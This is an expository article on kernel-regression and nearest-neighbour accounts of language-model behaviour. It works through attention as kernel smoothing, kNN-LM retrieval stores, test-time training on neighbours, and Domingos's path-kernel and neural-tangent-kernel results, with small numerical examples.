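# Kernel regression and nearest-neighbour models of language model behaviour

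## What a nearest-neighbour or kernel account of a language model claims

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Nearest-neighbour and kernel accounts are hypotheses about how the model computes the probabilities. According to them, the model in effect compares the input with stored examples and combines the answers attached to those examples, giving more weight to examples that more closely resemble the input. Proponents disagree about what the stored examples are and what counts as resemblance, and the evidence that would refute an account depends on both.

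Much of the interest is in in-context learning, where a model performs a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, illustrate it with a prompt in which one child slides on a slide and another swings on a swing. The model must name the place where both are playing, and the expected answer is "playground". Each worked input-label pair in a prompt is called a demonstration. For example, a prompt might give the demonstrations 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6 and then ask for the label of 5. Most people would answer 10. Whether a system that works by resemblance could also answer 10 depends on which estimator it uses.

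### The estimators, on three stored points

The nearest-neighbour rule returns the label of the stored example closest to the query (1-NN), or the average or vote of the k closest labels (k-NN). If the stored pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query is x = 5, the closest stored input is 3, so 1-NN returns 6. With k = 2, the rule averages 6 and 4 and returns 5. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that k-NN has the obvious defect of ignoring how close each of the k neighbours is.

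E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a remedy in 1964. Let a kernel be a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are, and let the scores be non-negative. The kernel smoother, or Nadaraya-Watson estimator, averages the stored labels in proportion to those scores:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a stored example's weight falls with distance from the query. With σ = 1, the stored inputs 1, 2 and 3 score about 0.0003, 0.011 and 0.135 against the query 5. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.002, 0.076 and 0.922, and the weighted average of the labels is 5.84. A bandwidth of 10 gives 4.04, close to the plain mean of 4. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the 1-NN answer of 6.

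*Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows the same trade-off on 40 noisy points from a wavy rising curve. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate follows the noise in individual labels, and with 2.0 it flattens the curve. With 0.5, it tracks the curve well except near the ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side. The query 5 in the three-point example is an extreme case of this edge problem.

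Linear regression instead assumes that the answer has the form wx, a line through the origin. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error, which is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 28/14 = 2, so the prediction is 10. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients to least squares, minimising Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + λw². The solution is w = 28/(14 + λ), so λ = 1 shrinks w to about 1.87 and the prediction to 9.33.

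Kernel ridge regression does the same fitting in the feature space that a kernel defines, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The solution is nevertheless a finite sum over the stored inputs, which *Semi-Infinite Linear Regression and Its Applications* (2021) writes as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where (K + λI)α = y

In the second equation, K is the table of kernel scores between all pairs of stored inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. Some texts, including *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa et al., 2018), average the squared error over the n examples, so nλ appears in place of λ and the penalty of 1 here corresponds to λ = 1/3. A predictor of this form, a weighted sum of kernels whose fitted weights may be negative, is called a kernel machine.

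With the linear kernel K(x, x′) = xx′ and a penalty of 1, the three fitted weights are 2/15, 4/15 and 6/15, and the prediction at 5 is 9.33, exactly what ridge regression gives. The kernel sum is the same function as the sloping line, even though it looks like a comparison with three remembered cases and the line looks like a rule. Writing a predictor as a sum over stored examples therefore does not show that it generalises by resemblance in any interesting sense.

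The smoother could not have reached 9.33 at any bandwidth. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one, so for any query its output lies between the smallest and largest stored labels, here 2 and 6. Kernel ridge regression does not constrain its weights this way. With the linear kernel, its prediction of 9.33 is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights of 1/3 on the label 2, 2/3 on the label 4 and 1 on the label 6, which sum to two.

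However, a kernel method can predict outside the range of the stored labels without having found the rule. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and the same penalty predicts about 0.37 at the query 5, below every stored label. It places a small negative weight on the label 4, and its predictions approach zero far from the data. The linear kernel did well because it only fits straight lines through the origin.

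### Attention as a kernel smoother

Most large language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. In another example from Craig and Tibshirani, Harvey plays with Jonny before "he" goes home. Attention should place a large weight from "he" to "Harvey", so that the new vector for "he" draws heavily on the vector for "Harvey".

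The layer first multiplies the vector x at the current position by a learned matrix, which gives a query q. Two more learned matrices turn each visible vector xᵢ into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer then takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by √d (d is the length of the key vector), exponentiates, and rescales the results to sum to one, an operation known as softmax. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

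output = Σ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

This is the smoother's formula with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) and value vectors in place of labels. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) sets out the identity formally. Shalizi, who reached it independently in 2023, credits that paper with what seems to be the first published statement of it.

The attention kernel is unusual in statistics because it need not be symmetric. The strict definition of a kernel, which kernel ridge regression relies on, requires x to be as similar to x′ as x′ is to x. Tsai and colleagues drop this requirement because separate matrices produce the queries and the keys. The attention weight from "he" to "Harvey" can therefore be large even when the weight from "Harvey" to "he" is small.

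Softmax attention weights keys by their dot products with the query, whereas a Gaussian kernel uses distances. Since ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k, the two sets of weights match when all the keys have the same length and the scaling of the scores matches the bandwidth. Craig and Tibshirani prove this for a simplified attention without learned matrices. *DiScoFormer* (2025) covers vectors of any length and finds one discrepancy, an extra factor that grows with the length of the key, so a long key can outweigh a nearer one.

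Softmax attention has an equivalent of kernel bandwidth. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one sharpens the weights, as a smaller σ would. In a three-key example in *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a factor of ten raises the weight on an exactly matching key from about two-thirds to 99.995 per cent. This effect depends on the exponential in softmax. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares softmax with linear attention, a simplified variant common in theoretical work that uses the raw dot products as weights. Rescaling the dot products doesn't change the relative weights on the labels, so linear attention has no adjustable bandwidth. Its weights can also be negative, so it is not a kernel smoother.

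The more important difference from the 1964 smoother is that training shapes the similarity. A Gaussian kernel on raw inputs measures distance the same way whatever the labels. Attention compares inputs in a learned feature space, made up of the model's internal vectors for them, and training can arrange that space so that inputs with similar answers lie close together. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, grade kernel methods by how far they adapt to the data. A fixed kernel does not adapt, some methods tune only the bandwidth, and others let the features themselves depend on the dataset. In-context methods belong to the last group because the representation of one example can depend on the other examples in the prompt. If learned features determine which examples count as similar, it is unclear how much "it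 only averages similar examples" explains. That question is central to a philosophical dispute about whether such an account is deflationary, that is, whether it reduces apparent understanding to a simpler process.

Some authors draw conclusions about the whole model from a fact about one layer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) observes that an attention layer is a learnable kernel smoother and concludes that the Transformer's "magic" is less mysterious, because the Transformer is a nonparametric smoother with a tuned kernel. The identity between attention and kernel smoothing does not support a conclusion that broad. It concerns value vectors, which need not encode labels. Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, with different kernels, and combines them linearly with coefficients that may be negative.

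After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Shalizi notes that such a network can approximate any reasonable function if it has enough units. From the second layer on, the stored items are mixtures made by earlier layers rather than the original tokens.

A model can contain a kernel smoother even if its output does not depend on the demonstrations in the prompt. For example, in a toy model, the attention layer puts all its weight on the query's own position, and the feed-forward network doubles whatever number it receives. The attention layer is a kernel smoother, but the model answers 10 to the query 5 whether or not the prompt contains demonstrations.

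### Three claims under one name

What the literature calls a kernel or nearest-neighbour view covers at least three claims, and a result that damages one can leave another untouched.

Smoothing over the prompt is the claim that, during in-context learning, a model's answer is approximately a weighted average of the demonstrations' labels, with weights that depend on how similar each demonstration is to the query in the model's learned feature space. This is the easiest claim to test because the demonstrations are few and visible in the prompt. Researchers have proposed it for GPT-J, an openly released language model. It does not cover how the model learned useful features or what the model does when the prompt contains no demonstrations.

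An account based on smoothing over the training set treats the model's training text as the store of examples. In Shalizi's sketch, the procedure is to take the recent context, find similar contexts in the training data, and sample from the words that followed them. Some smoothing is unavoidable, because many contexts never occurred in training and a model that counted only exact matches would find no match for them. But Shalizi lists the objection that the training data are not kept for comparison. By his count, the systems hold roughly 10⁹ to 10¹¹ numbers as weights, far fewer than storing their training text would require. The claim must therefore be either that engineers attach an actual store of training examples to the model, or that the trained weights behave as if such a store were there. The second claim is much harder to test, since nobody can observe the lookup.

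Describing a language model as a kernel machine on fixed features means claiming that only the weights on the stored examples adjust to the labels, while the features stay the same. The examples can come from the prompt or from the training set. Such a machine can extrapolate, as the 9.33 shows, so an answer outside the range of the labels is evidence against smoothing over the prompt but not against a kernel machine. Feature learning, a change in the network's internal representation during training, would be evidence against a kernel machine. Whether the features are fixed is a subtler question for a prompt, because the model's weights do not change but its representation of a demonstration may still shift with the rest of the prompt.

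### Signs that experiments can look for

The estimators respond differently to changes in the stored examples. The table shows their predictions for the query 5 with the original examples, with (3, 6) removed, and with an irrelevant second number added to every input. In the last case, the stored inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 4), the query is (5, 0), and each label is still twice the first number.

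| Estimator | Original three pairs | Without (3, 6) | With an irrelevant second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian smoother, bandwidth 1 | 5.84 | 3.94 | 3.95 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 8.47 |
| Least squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Staying within the label range is the most decisive of the signs, because it follows from the smoother's formula for any kernel, learned or not. A single numerical answer clearly above the largest label in the prompt rules out a smoother over those labels. The sign is useless when the only possible labels are categories such as "positive" and "negative", since any answer is then in range. It is also useless when the correct answer lies between the stored labels.

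The models in the top two rows of the table fail when close examples are removed, unlike the one in the bottom row. Removing close examples is the usual test for exemplar-based generalisation, which judges a new input by its overall resemblance to stored examples and is called case-based reasoning in the literature on arithmetic. Rule-based generalisation instead applies a compact rule that ignores irrelevant features and does not depend on which examples lie nearby. Ridge regression also loses a little accuracy, because the penalty weighs more heavily when there are fewer data, so a modest decline does not show that a model relies on exemplars. The experimenter also has to know which examples are close in the model's learned feature space, and these may not be the ones that look similar on the page.

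The formulas in all four rows of the table sum over the examples, so the order of the examples does not affect the result. Shuffling the examples therefore cannot distinguish a smoother from a regression, but it can distinguish both from a procedure that works through the examples one at a time. Tsai and colleagues stress that attention by itself is also indifferent to order; a transformer is sensitive to order because its designers add information about position to each token. In models that generate text, a mask also prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones, so the representation of an early demonstration cannot draw on a later one. If shuffling the demonstrations changes a model's answers, the model is not averaging over their content alone, though it could still be averaging over representations that include position.

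The last column shows the effect of giving weight to an irrelevant feature. The second number doesn't affect the label, but it makes (2, 4) the nearest neighbour instead of (3, 6) and lowers the smoother's answer too. Ridge regression also gives the second number a small coefficient, about 0.22, while least squares gives it none. A smoother with a learned kernel can avoid the problem by learning a scale near zero for an irrelevant coordinate, which removes it from the comparison. In an exercise in *Queries, Keys, and Values*, students learn a separate scale for each of five coordinates, only one of which matters. Sensitivity to irrelevant features is therefore evidence against a clean rule, but a model that ignores them could be using either a rule or resemblance in a feature space from which training has already removed them.

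## A language model with an explicit store of neighbours

Engineers can make the nearest-neighbour account true by construction by attaching a store of training examples to a finished language model. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known system of this kind, kNN-LM, which mixes the model's own prediction with one from retrieved examples. Researchers can measure what retrieval adds by switching it off.

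### How kNN-LM predicts a token

To build the store, a program runs the trained model once over a collection of text, without changing the model's weights. At each position, it saves the model's vector for the preceding text and the token that came next. The vector comes from the model's last layer, just before the feed-forward network. A collection of 103 million tokens gives about 103 million pairs.

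At test time, the model turns the current context into a vector of the same kind, and a search program finds the k stored vectors closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. Each neighbour has weight e^(−d), where d is its squared distance from the query. The program adds up the weights of neighbours that share a next token and divides each sum by the total weight to give the probability distribution p_kNN.

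Suppose three retrieved contexts lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 and continue with "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon". Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so p_kNN gives "Paris" a probability of 0.503/0.553 = 0.91 and "Lyon" 0.09. The last step mixes this distribution with the base model's own, p_LM:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

With λ = 0.25 and a base probability of 0.40 for "Paris", the mixture gives 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.53.

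The retrieval component is a kernel smoother with a Gaussian kernel, cut off after k neighbours, whose labels are tokens instead of numbers. A smoother with numeric labels cannot predict a value outside their range, and similarly p_kNN gives zero probability to any token that follows none of the retrieved contexts. If "Nice" is such a token and the base model gives it a probability of 0.10, the mixture with λ = 0.25 gives it 0.075. At this λ, the nearest-neighbour account describes a quarter of the output, and how the model computes the other three quarters remains an open question.

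### The gains in perplexity

The usual score for such systems is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the true next token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 20.

Khandelwal and colleagues started from a transformer with 247 million weights, trained on WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. A store made from the same training text lowered the model's test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a cache of recent passages from the test document lowered it to 15.79, the best published result at the time. On a corpus of books, a store lowered perplexity from 11.89 to 10.89. The models had already trained on every example in these stores, so the stores added no new training data.

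In another experiment, the store was much larger than the training set. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and the same architecture trained on about three billion tokens scored 15.17. When the first model retrieved from a store of those three billion tokens, it scored 13.73, so retrieving from the larger corpus worked better than training on it. However, only the size of the network was held fixed, and the store's keys take up roughly 184 gigabytes at 64 bytes per compressed vector, compared with about one gigabyte for the network's weights. A bigger network might have made better use of the extra text.

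A store can also adapt a model to a new kind of text. The model trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a store of books. A model trained on books had a perplexity of 11.89, so the store closed about 63 per cent of the gap.

These were small models by later standards. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, attached a store of 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia, to Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 9.70 to 9.32, a drop of about 4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the 2019 experiment. Using a store made from mathematics textbooks instead raised perplexity to 10.37.

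### Where the gain comes from

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the store helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, which fits the idea that it remembers rare phrases the network has forgotten. But when they trained a second network until it had memorised the whole training set and mixed its predictions with the base model's, perplexity improved by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. Mixing in an n-gram model, which counts short word sequences, improved perplexity by only 0.2.

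An example from Khandelwal and colleagues suggests why counting word sequences is not enough. The test passage describes a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s and ends with "impact on the". Several retrieved contexts end in the same three words, but the one about the same team received 99.8 per cent of the weight. It was followed by "development", the correct next token, to which the base model had given a probability of only 0.124. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that the network is good at identifying similar contexts, and that it would lose some of this ability if it also had to memorise every continuation.

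Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for the cause in the architecture. They point out that the output layer of an ordinary language model already compares vectors. It takes the dot product of the context's vector with one learned vector for each word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The store also compares vectors, but it has roughly 5,000 per word, each recorded from a real context. It takes its context vector from before the last layer's feed-forward network, whereas the output layer takes it from after.

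To separate these differences, Xu and colleagues removed the store and trained a second output layer on the earlier vector, again with one learned vector per word. Mixing the two output layers lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, while the comparable kNN-LM reached 19.10. They estimated that the second output layer recovered about 55 per cent of the kNN-LM's gain without looking up any stored example, so much of that gain came from using a second representation of the context.

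Stored examples still seem to matter for the remaining gap. Giving each word more trainable vectors did not close it, but adding more real contexts to the store kept improving the result, up to the full store.

For speed, kNN-LM uses software that finds approximately the nearest vectors. This approximate search also gave better predictions, with a perplexity of 19.17 compared with 19.74 for an exact search with exact distances. The result was unexpected, because exact search should do at least as well if the system works simply by finding the most similar examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that imprecision keeps the retrieval half from overfitting to training data the model has already seen. They also varied a temperature that divides the distances before the exponential, which in effect changes the kernel's bandwidth. Exact search remained somewhat worse at its best temperature, so a poor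 choice of bandwidth does not fully explain the result.

### Lower perplexity without better text or reasoning

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that, for any λ above zero, the mixture improves the prediction of a token exactly when p_kNN is higher than p_LM for that token. Perplexity can fall even if this happens infrequently, because the loss on each token is limited. With λ = 0.25, even a token with p_kNN = 0 keeps three quarters of its base probability. The possible gains are far larger. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a sentence about Anzac Day appears almost word for word in the training text, and the mixture raises the probability of the next word from 0.025 to 0.27. In log probability, which perplexity is based on, this gain outweighs the maximum losses on eight other tokens combined.

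Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, added retrieval from a WikiText-103 store to a small GPT-2 model. Perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6, but retrieval improved the prediction of only 42 per cent of tokens and made the rest worse.

They then had the model continue 5,000 passages, with and without the store. With the store, one automatic measure of resemblance to human text rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.793, but the text was harder for GPT-3, a larger model, to predict; its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 14.8. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the base model's text 51 per cent of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it showed no sign of an improvement to match the drop in the model's own perplexity.

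Part of the explanation may be that a perplexity test always gives the model human-written context, while a model writing freely must search the store using its own earlier words. Wang and colleagues found that the retrieved distribution flattened faster than the base model's as the continuation got longer. They suspect that generated text drifts away from the contexts in the store.

Geng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 22 datasets. They expected retrieval to help with tasks that a system can solve by matching patterns, such as judging sentiment, and they report improvements on most of these. But the effects differed even between two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. With the news and Wikipedia store, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 64.3 to 71.4 per cent on one test and fell from 70.8 to 61.4 per cent on the other.

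On six sets of questions that require knowledge and inference, the same store lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons, 14 times by less than a percentage point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2 fell from 14.8 to 12.1 per cent and Llama-3 from 45.7 to 44.3, while Mistral barely changed. The phrase "shallow reasoning" in the paper's title describes the lack of any gain better than the size of most losses.

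The failures show how similar passages can mislead the system. One question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks how many instruments there are. The base model correctly answered 11. The store supplied passages in which a number also came next, including one about the completion time of a delivery route, and the combined system answered 10. The neighbours were good evidence that the next token should be a number, but not of which number it should be. The combined system made a similar mistake on a question about an actor who had appeared in two television series. The retrieved passages concerned only one of the series, and the system named an actor from it who did not fit the other.

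Geng and colleagues also tested whether better retrieval would solve the problem. They built stores from the test questions and answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the score rose from 25.1 to 49.9. Poor retrieval had clearly been a large part of the problem, but the score stayed below 50 even with this unrealistic store. In a separate test on two datasets, the best λ they found was close to zero, which means nearly ignoring the store. All of these results come from models with seven or eight billion weights and stores of at most 610 million tokens, and larger models and stores might behave differently.

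### Training on the neighbours instead of averaging them

Retrieved examples can also be used to update the model's weights. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) retrieve whole texts that resemble the test text, using vectors from a separate network for the search. They train the model for one step on each neighbour, or on each chunk of a long one, starting with the nearest. They then measure the model's predictions on the test text and restore the original weights.

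Test-time training descends from locally weighted regression, which fits a new line for each query and weights nearby data most heavily. A local fit can predict a value outside the range of its neighbours' labels, as least squares did when it predicted 10 in the doubling example. Test-time training therefore uses similarity to choose the data but does not have to predict by averaging their labels.

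Hardt and Sun drew the neighbours from the Pile, a public collection of 210 million text sequences in 22 parts. They measured bits per byte, which, like perplexity, falls as predictions improve. With 50 neighbours, it fell by about 20 per cent overall and by more than 60 per cent on computer code. Because they searched with the same text they scored, the neighbours might have revealed the answer to the model. To check, they searched with the first half of each text and scored only the second half, and the results hardly changed.

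Test-time training also outperformed a version of kNN-LM, but the comparison is weak evidence about the original system. Searching a token-level store of the Pile would have taken too much computation, so the version tested retrieved one set of documents for the whole test text instead of new neighbours for every token.

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment on parts of the Pile with 20 neighbours. The table gives bits per byte after test-time training as a percentage of the value before training, so figures above 100 mean predictions got worse.

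| Model | Trained on all of the Pile | Code from GitHub | European Parliament proceedings | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million weights) | No | 51 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | No | 27 | 65 | 72 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | Yes | 73 | 113 | 101 |

The small GPT-2 gained much less on general text, where bits per byte fell only to 93 per cent on Wikipedia and 96 per cent on books. The largest gains came on specialised text that a model had not trained on, where neighbours supply new information. GPT-Neo, which had already trained on the collection, gained nothing on two of the three parts. The 113 per cent comes from only 31 test texts, and Hardt and Sun found 101 per cent there with 50 neighbours. GPT-Neo did improve on code in both studies, even though it had trained on that material.

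### What the store implies about models without one

The kNN-LM result is evidence against a strong form of the training-set account, in which a base model's output is already the similarity-weighted average p_kNN. If it were, mixing p_kNN back in would change nothing. But the mixture helped even with examples from the model's own training set, so the model was not fully using those neighbours, at least not in the way the store does.

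A defender of the account could reply that the base model does smooth over its training data, but with a different kernel. Xu and colleagues' second output layer gives this reply some support, because changing the representation alone produced about half of the gain. However, an account that doesn't specify its kernel can be made to fit almost any result. GPT-Neo's results on parliamentary proceedings and mathematics are just as ambiguous. A model that gains nothing from retrieving its training examples may already behave as if it retrieved them, or it may have learned regularities that make retrieval unnecessary.

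The store in turn depends on the model, which supplies the feature space. In Khandelwal and colleagues' validation tests, measuring similarity with the vector from before the last feed-forward network lowered perplexity from 17.96 to 16.06. With the same stored examples, using the final output vector lowered it only to 17.07, about half the improvement. Retrieval explains how the system uses a relevant example once it has found one, but the trained network places relevant examples close together in the feature space.

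Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, prove a result that helps explain why closeness is useful. Let f and f′ be a model's final vectors for two contexts, and let L be the length of the longest word vector in its output layer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's two next-word predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most 2L‖f − f′‖. Contexts with nearby vectors must therefore receive similar predictions. Any smooth function treats nearby inputs alike, so this doesn't show that the model looks anything up. The doubling rule gives 10 for 5 and 10.2 for 5.1 without consulting any examples.

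Recent engineering work makes it even harder to tell a store from a network. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that a WikiText-103 store takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even for the smallest GPT-2, although the text itself takes up about half a gigabyte. Its solution is to train a network to imitate p_kNN and use it instead of the store. *MemSFT* (2026) also uses a store to provide training targets, but not when the model runs. To the extent that such imitation succeeds, a model's outputs match those of a nearest-neighbour search without the model performing one, so agreement with a nearest-neighbour prediction can show that a model behaves as if it had a store but not that it searches one.

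## Trained networks rewritten as sums over their training examples

A language model without an attached store still carries traces of its training text, because every example slightly changed its weights. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up those changes and concluded that a trained network of any architecture is approximately a kernel machine whose stored points are its training examples. If he is right, a version of the training-set account holds for every language model. This would not make the model a smoother, because the coefficients on the examples can be negative.

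### Deriving the path kernel

Training reduces a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient ∇L lists the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a small step in the opposite direction. Domingos lets the step size shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path known as gradient flow:

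dw/dt = −∇L

Let f(x) be the model's output for a query x, such as its score for one possible next token. As the weights move, the output moves at a rate that depends on how sensitive it is to each weight:

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dw/dt = −∇f(x)·∇L

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples. By the chain rule, ∇L = Σ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output on example i. With half the squared error as the loss, L′ᵢ is the output minus the label. Substituting gives

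df(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

The dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) is the tangent kernel. It is large when the two outputs respond to the same weights in the same direction, so correcting the model on xᵢ also shifts its answer to x. Inputs that are far apart can still have a large kernel value. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close to one another in gradient space.

Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final output, where f₀ is the model before training:

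f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) dt

Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of the tangent kernel over training. Dividing each example's term by its path kernel gives a coefficient aᵢ, which is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment. The output then has the form of a kernel machine:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

In the doubling example, let the model be f(x) = wx, starting from w = 0, with the stored pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Gradient flow on half the squared error takes w to 2. For the query 5, the three examples contribute 0.71, 2.86 and 6.43, which add up to the trained model's output of 10.

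Domingos uses the formula to describe a network's weights as a superposition of its training examples, and suggests that this helps explain why networks reproduce memorised examples and fail on queries far from their training data. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. In his view, the features are the gradients of a function that the engineers chose in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them.

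### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are fixed after training, and only the kernel scores change from one query to the next. Domingos acknowledges that his coefficients and the starting term f₀(x) depend on the query.

Suppose that L′ᵢ for some training example is −4 in the first half of training and −1 in the second, with each half lasting one unit of time. The example's tangent-kernel score with query A is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second, while its score with query B is 3 and then 1. Both path kernels equal 4, but the example adds 7 to the answer for A and 13 to the answer for B. Its coefficient is therefore 1.75 for A and 3.25 for B, so the path kernel between a query and an example does not determine how much the example contributes.

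Domingos notes that the loss derivatives can instead go inside the kernel, which makes every coefficient −1. But then the similarity score includes the history of the model's errors on one of the two inputs, so it is no longer symmetric.

The kernel also depends on the entire training run, so evaluating the sum for a new query requires the model's gradient at that query for every stage of training. Anyone with that information also has the finished network and could run it instead, so the formula gives no new predictions.

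The formula also does not support Domingos's doubt about representations, because it is equally valid whether features change a great deal or not at all. The tangent kernel depends on the current weights, so it changes whenever training changes the network's internal vectors. The sum therefore includes the results of feature learning through the kernel.

### Exact sums for finite training steps

The derivation assumes that training follows a smooth path, but real training takes steps of finite size. Domingos considers the smooth path a good approximation at typical step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) measured the error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* and found it significant at the step sizes that engineers use.

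Bell and colleagues removed the error by accounting for how the weights move within each training step. Gradient descent computes the training gradients once, at the start of the step, and then moves the weights in a straight line. They therefore hold the training gradients fixed and average the query's gradient along that line. The result is exact, but it is a sum of separate kernel machines, one for each training step.

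Bell and colleagues can merge their kernel machines into one if the loss derivatives stay constant throughout training. They show that the derivatives are constant for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct label, if the log probabilities are treated as the model's outputs. The derivative for the correct label is then always −1. The merged machine meets the strict definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients do not depend on the query, but its kernel still sums over the whole training run. The starting model must also give the same output for every input, which they ensure by setting the final layer's weights to zero. A pretrained language model does not meet that condition when fine-tuning begins.

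In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the exact version to AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using past gradients and also shrinks the weights. Shrinking the weights adds a term that doesn't come from any training example. They checked the formula on two small image classifiers and on a transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. When they evaluated the query's gradient at 100 points within each training step, the sum reproduced every decision of all three networks. With 10 points, it reproduced 74.8 per cent of the transformer's decisions and more than 99 per cent of the image classifiers'. The theorem guarantees a match however the networks generalise, so the perfect match confirms the calculation but is not evidence that they generalise by resemblance.

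The full calculation is also enormous, with one entry for each combination of training step, weight, training example and output. A billion weights, a billion examples and 100,000 steps would produce 10²³ entries for a single output. Eichin and colleagues reduce the computation by summing over some of these dimensions and skipping training steps, and report results for a language model with 1.7 billion weights.

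### The neural tangent kernel and feature learning

The objections are much weaker if the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. A constant kernel cancels out of the weighted average that defines aᵢ, so the coefficients no longer depend on the query. The trained model then equals the initial model plus an ordinary kernel machine, and a researcher can compute the kernel before training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel becomes a fixed function and stays constant during training as the number of units in each hidden layer grows to infinity. Their result applies to networks with randomly chosen starting weights, scaled according to the width of the layers. In an ordinary network, the kernel is random at the start and varies during training. Each hidden unit changes less as the network widens, but the units' combined change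 is still enough to fit the data.

For squared error, the fixed kernel also predicts the speed of learning. It divides the error into components, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The doubling example has one component, with λ = 14, so w = 2 − 2e^(−14t), which approaches 2. Components with larger eigenvalues shrink faster, which is a reason to stop training early if those with small eigenvalues are mostly noise.

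In this limit, however, the kernel depends only on the network's depth, the function its units apply and the spread of its starting weights. A language model's measure of similarity would therefore be fixed before it trained on any text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this the lazy regime and contrasts it with a rich regime, where the kernel evolves towards the target function. It notes that practical networks are often far from the lazy limit.

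The two-layer model f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) shows how feature learning changes the kernel. Suppose it is trained on the doubling example with the irrelevant second number, where the inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 4), starting from u₁ = u₂ = 0 and a small v. The tangent kernel is initially proportional to x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which weights both coordinates equally, and ends up approximately 4x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′. Training has doubled the relative weight of the useful coordinate, so a kernel computed before training would measure the wrong similarity.

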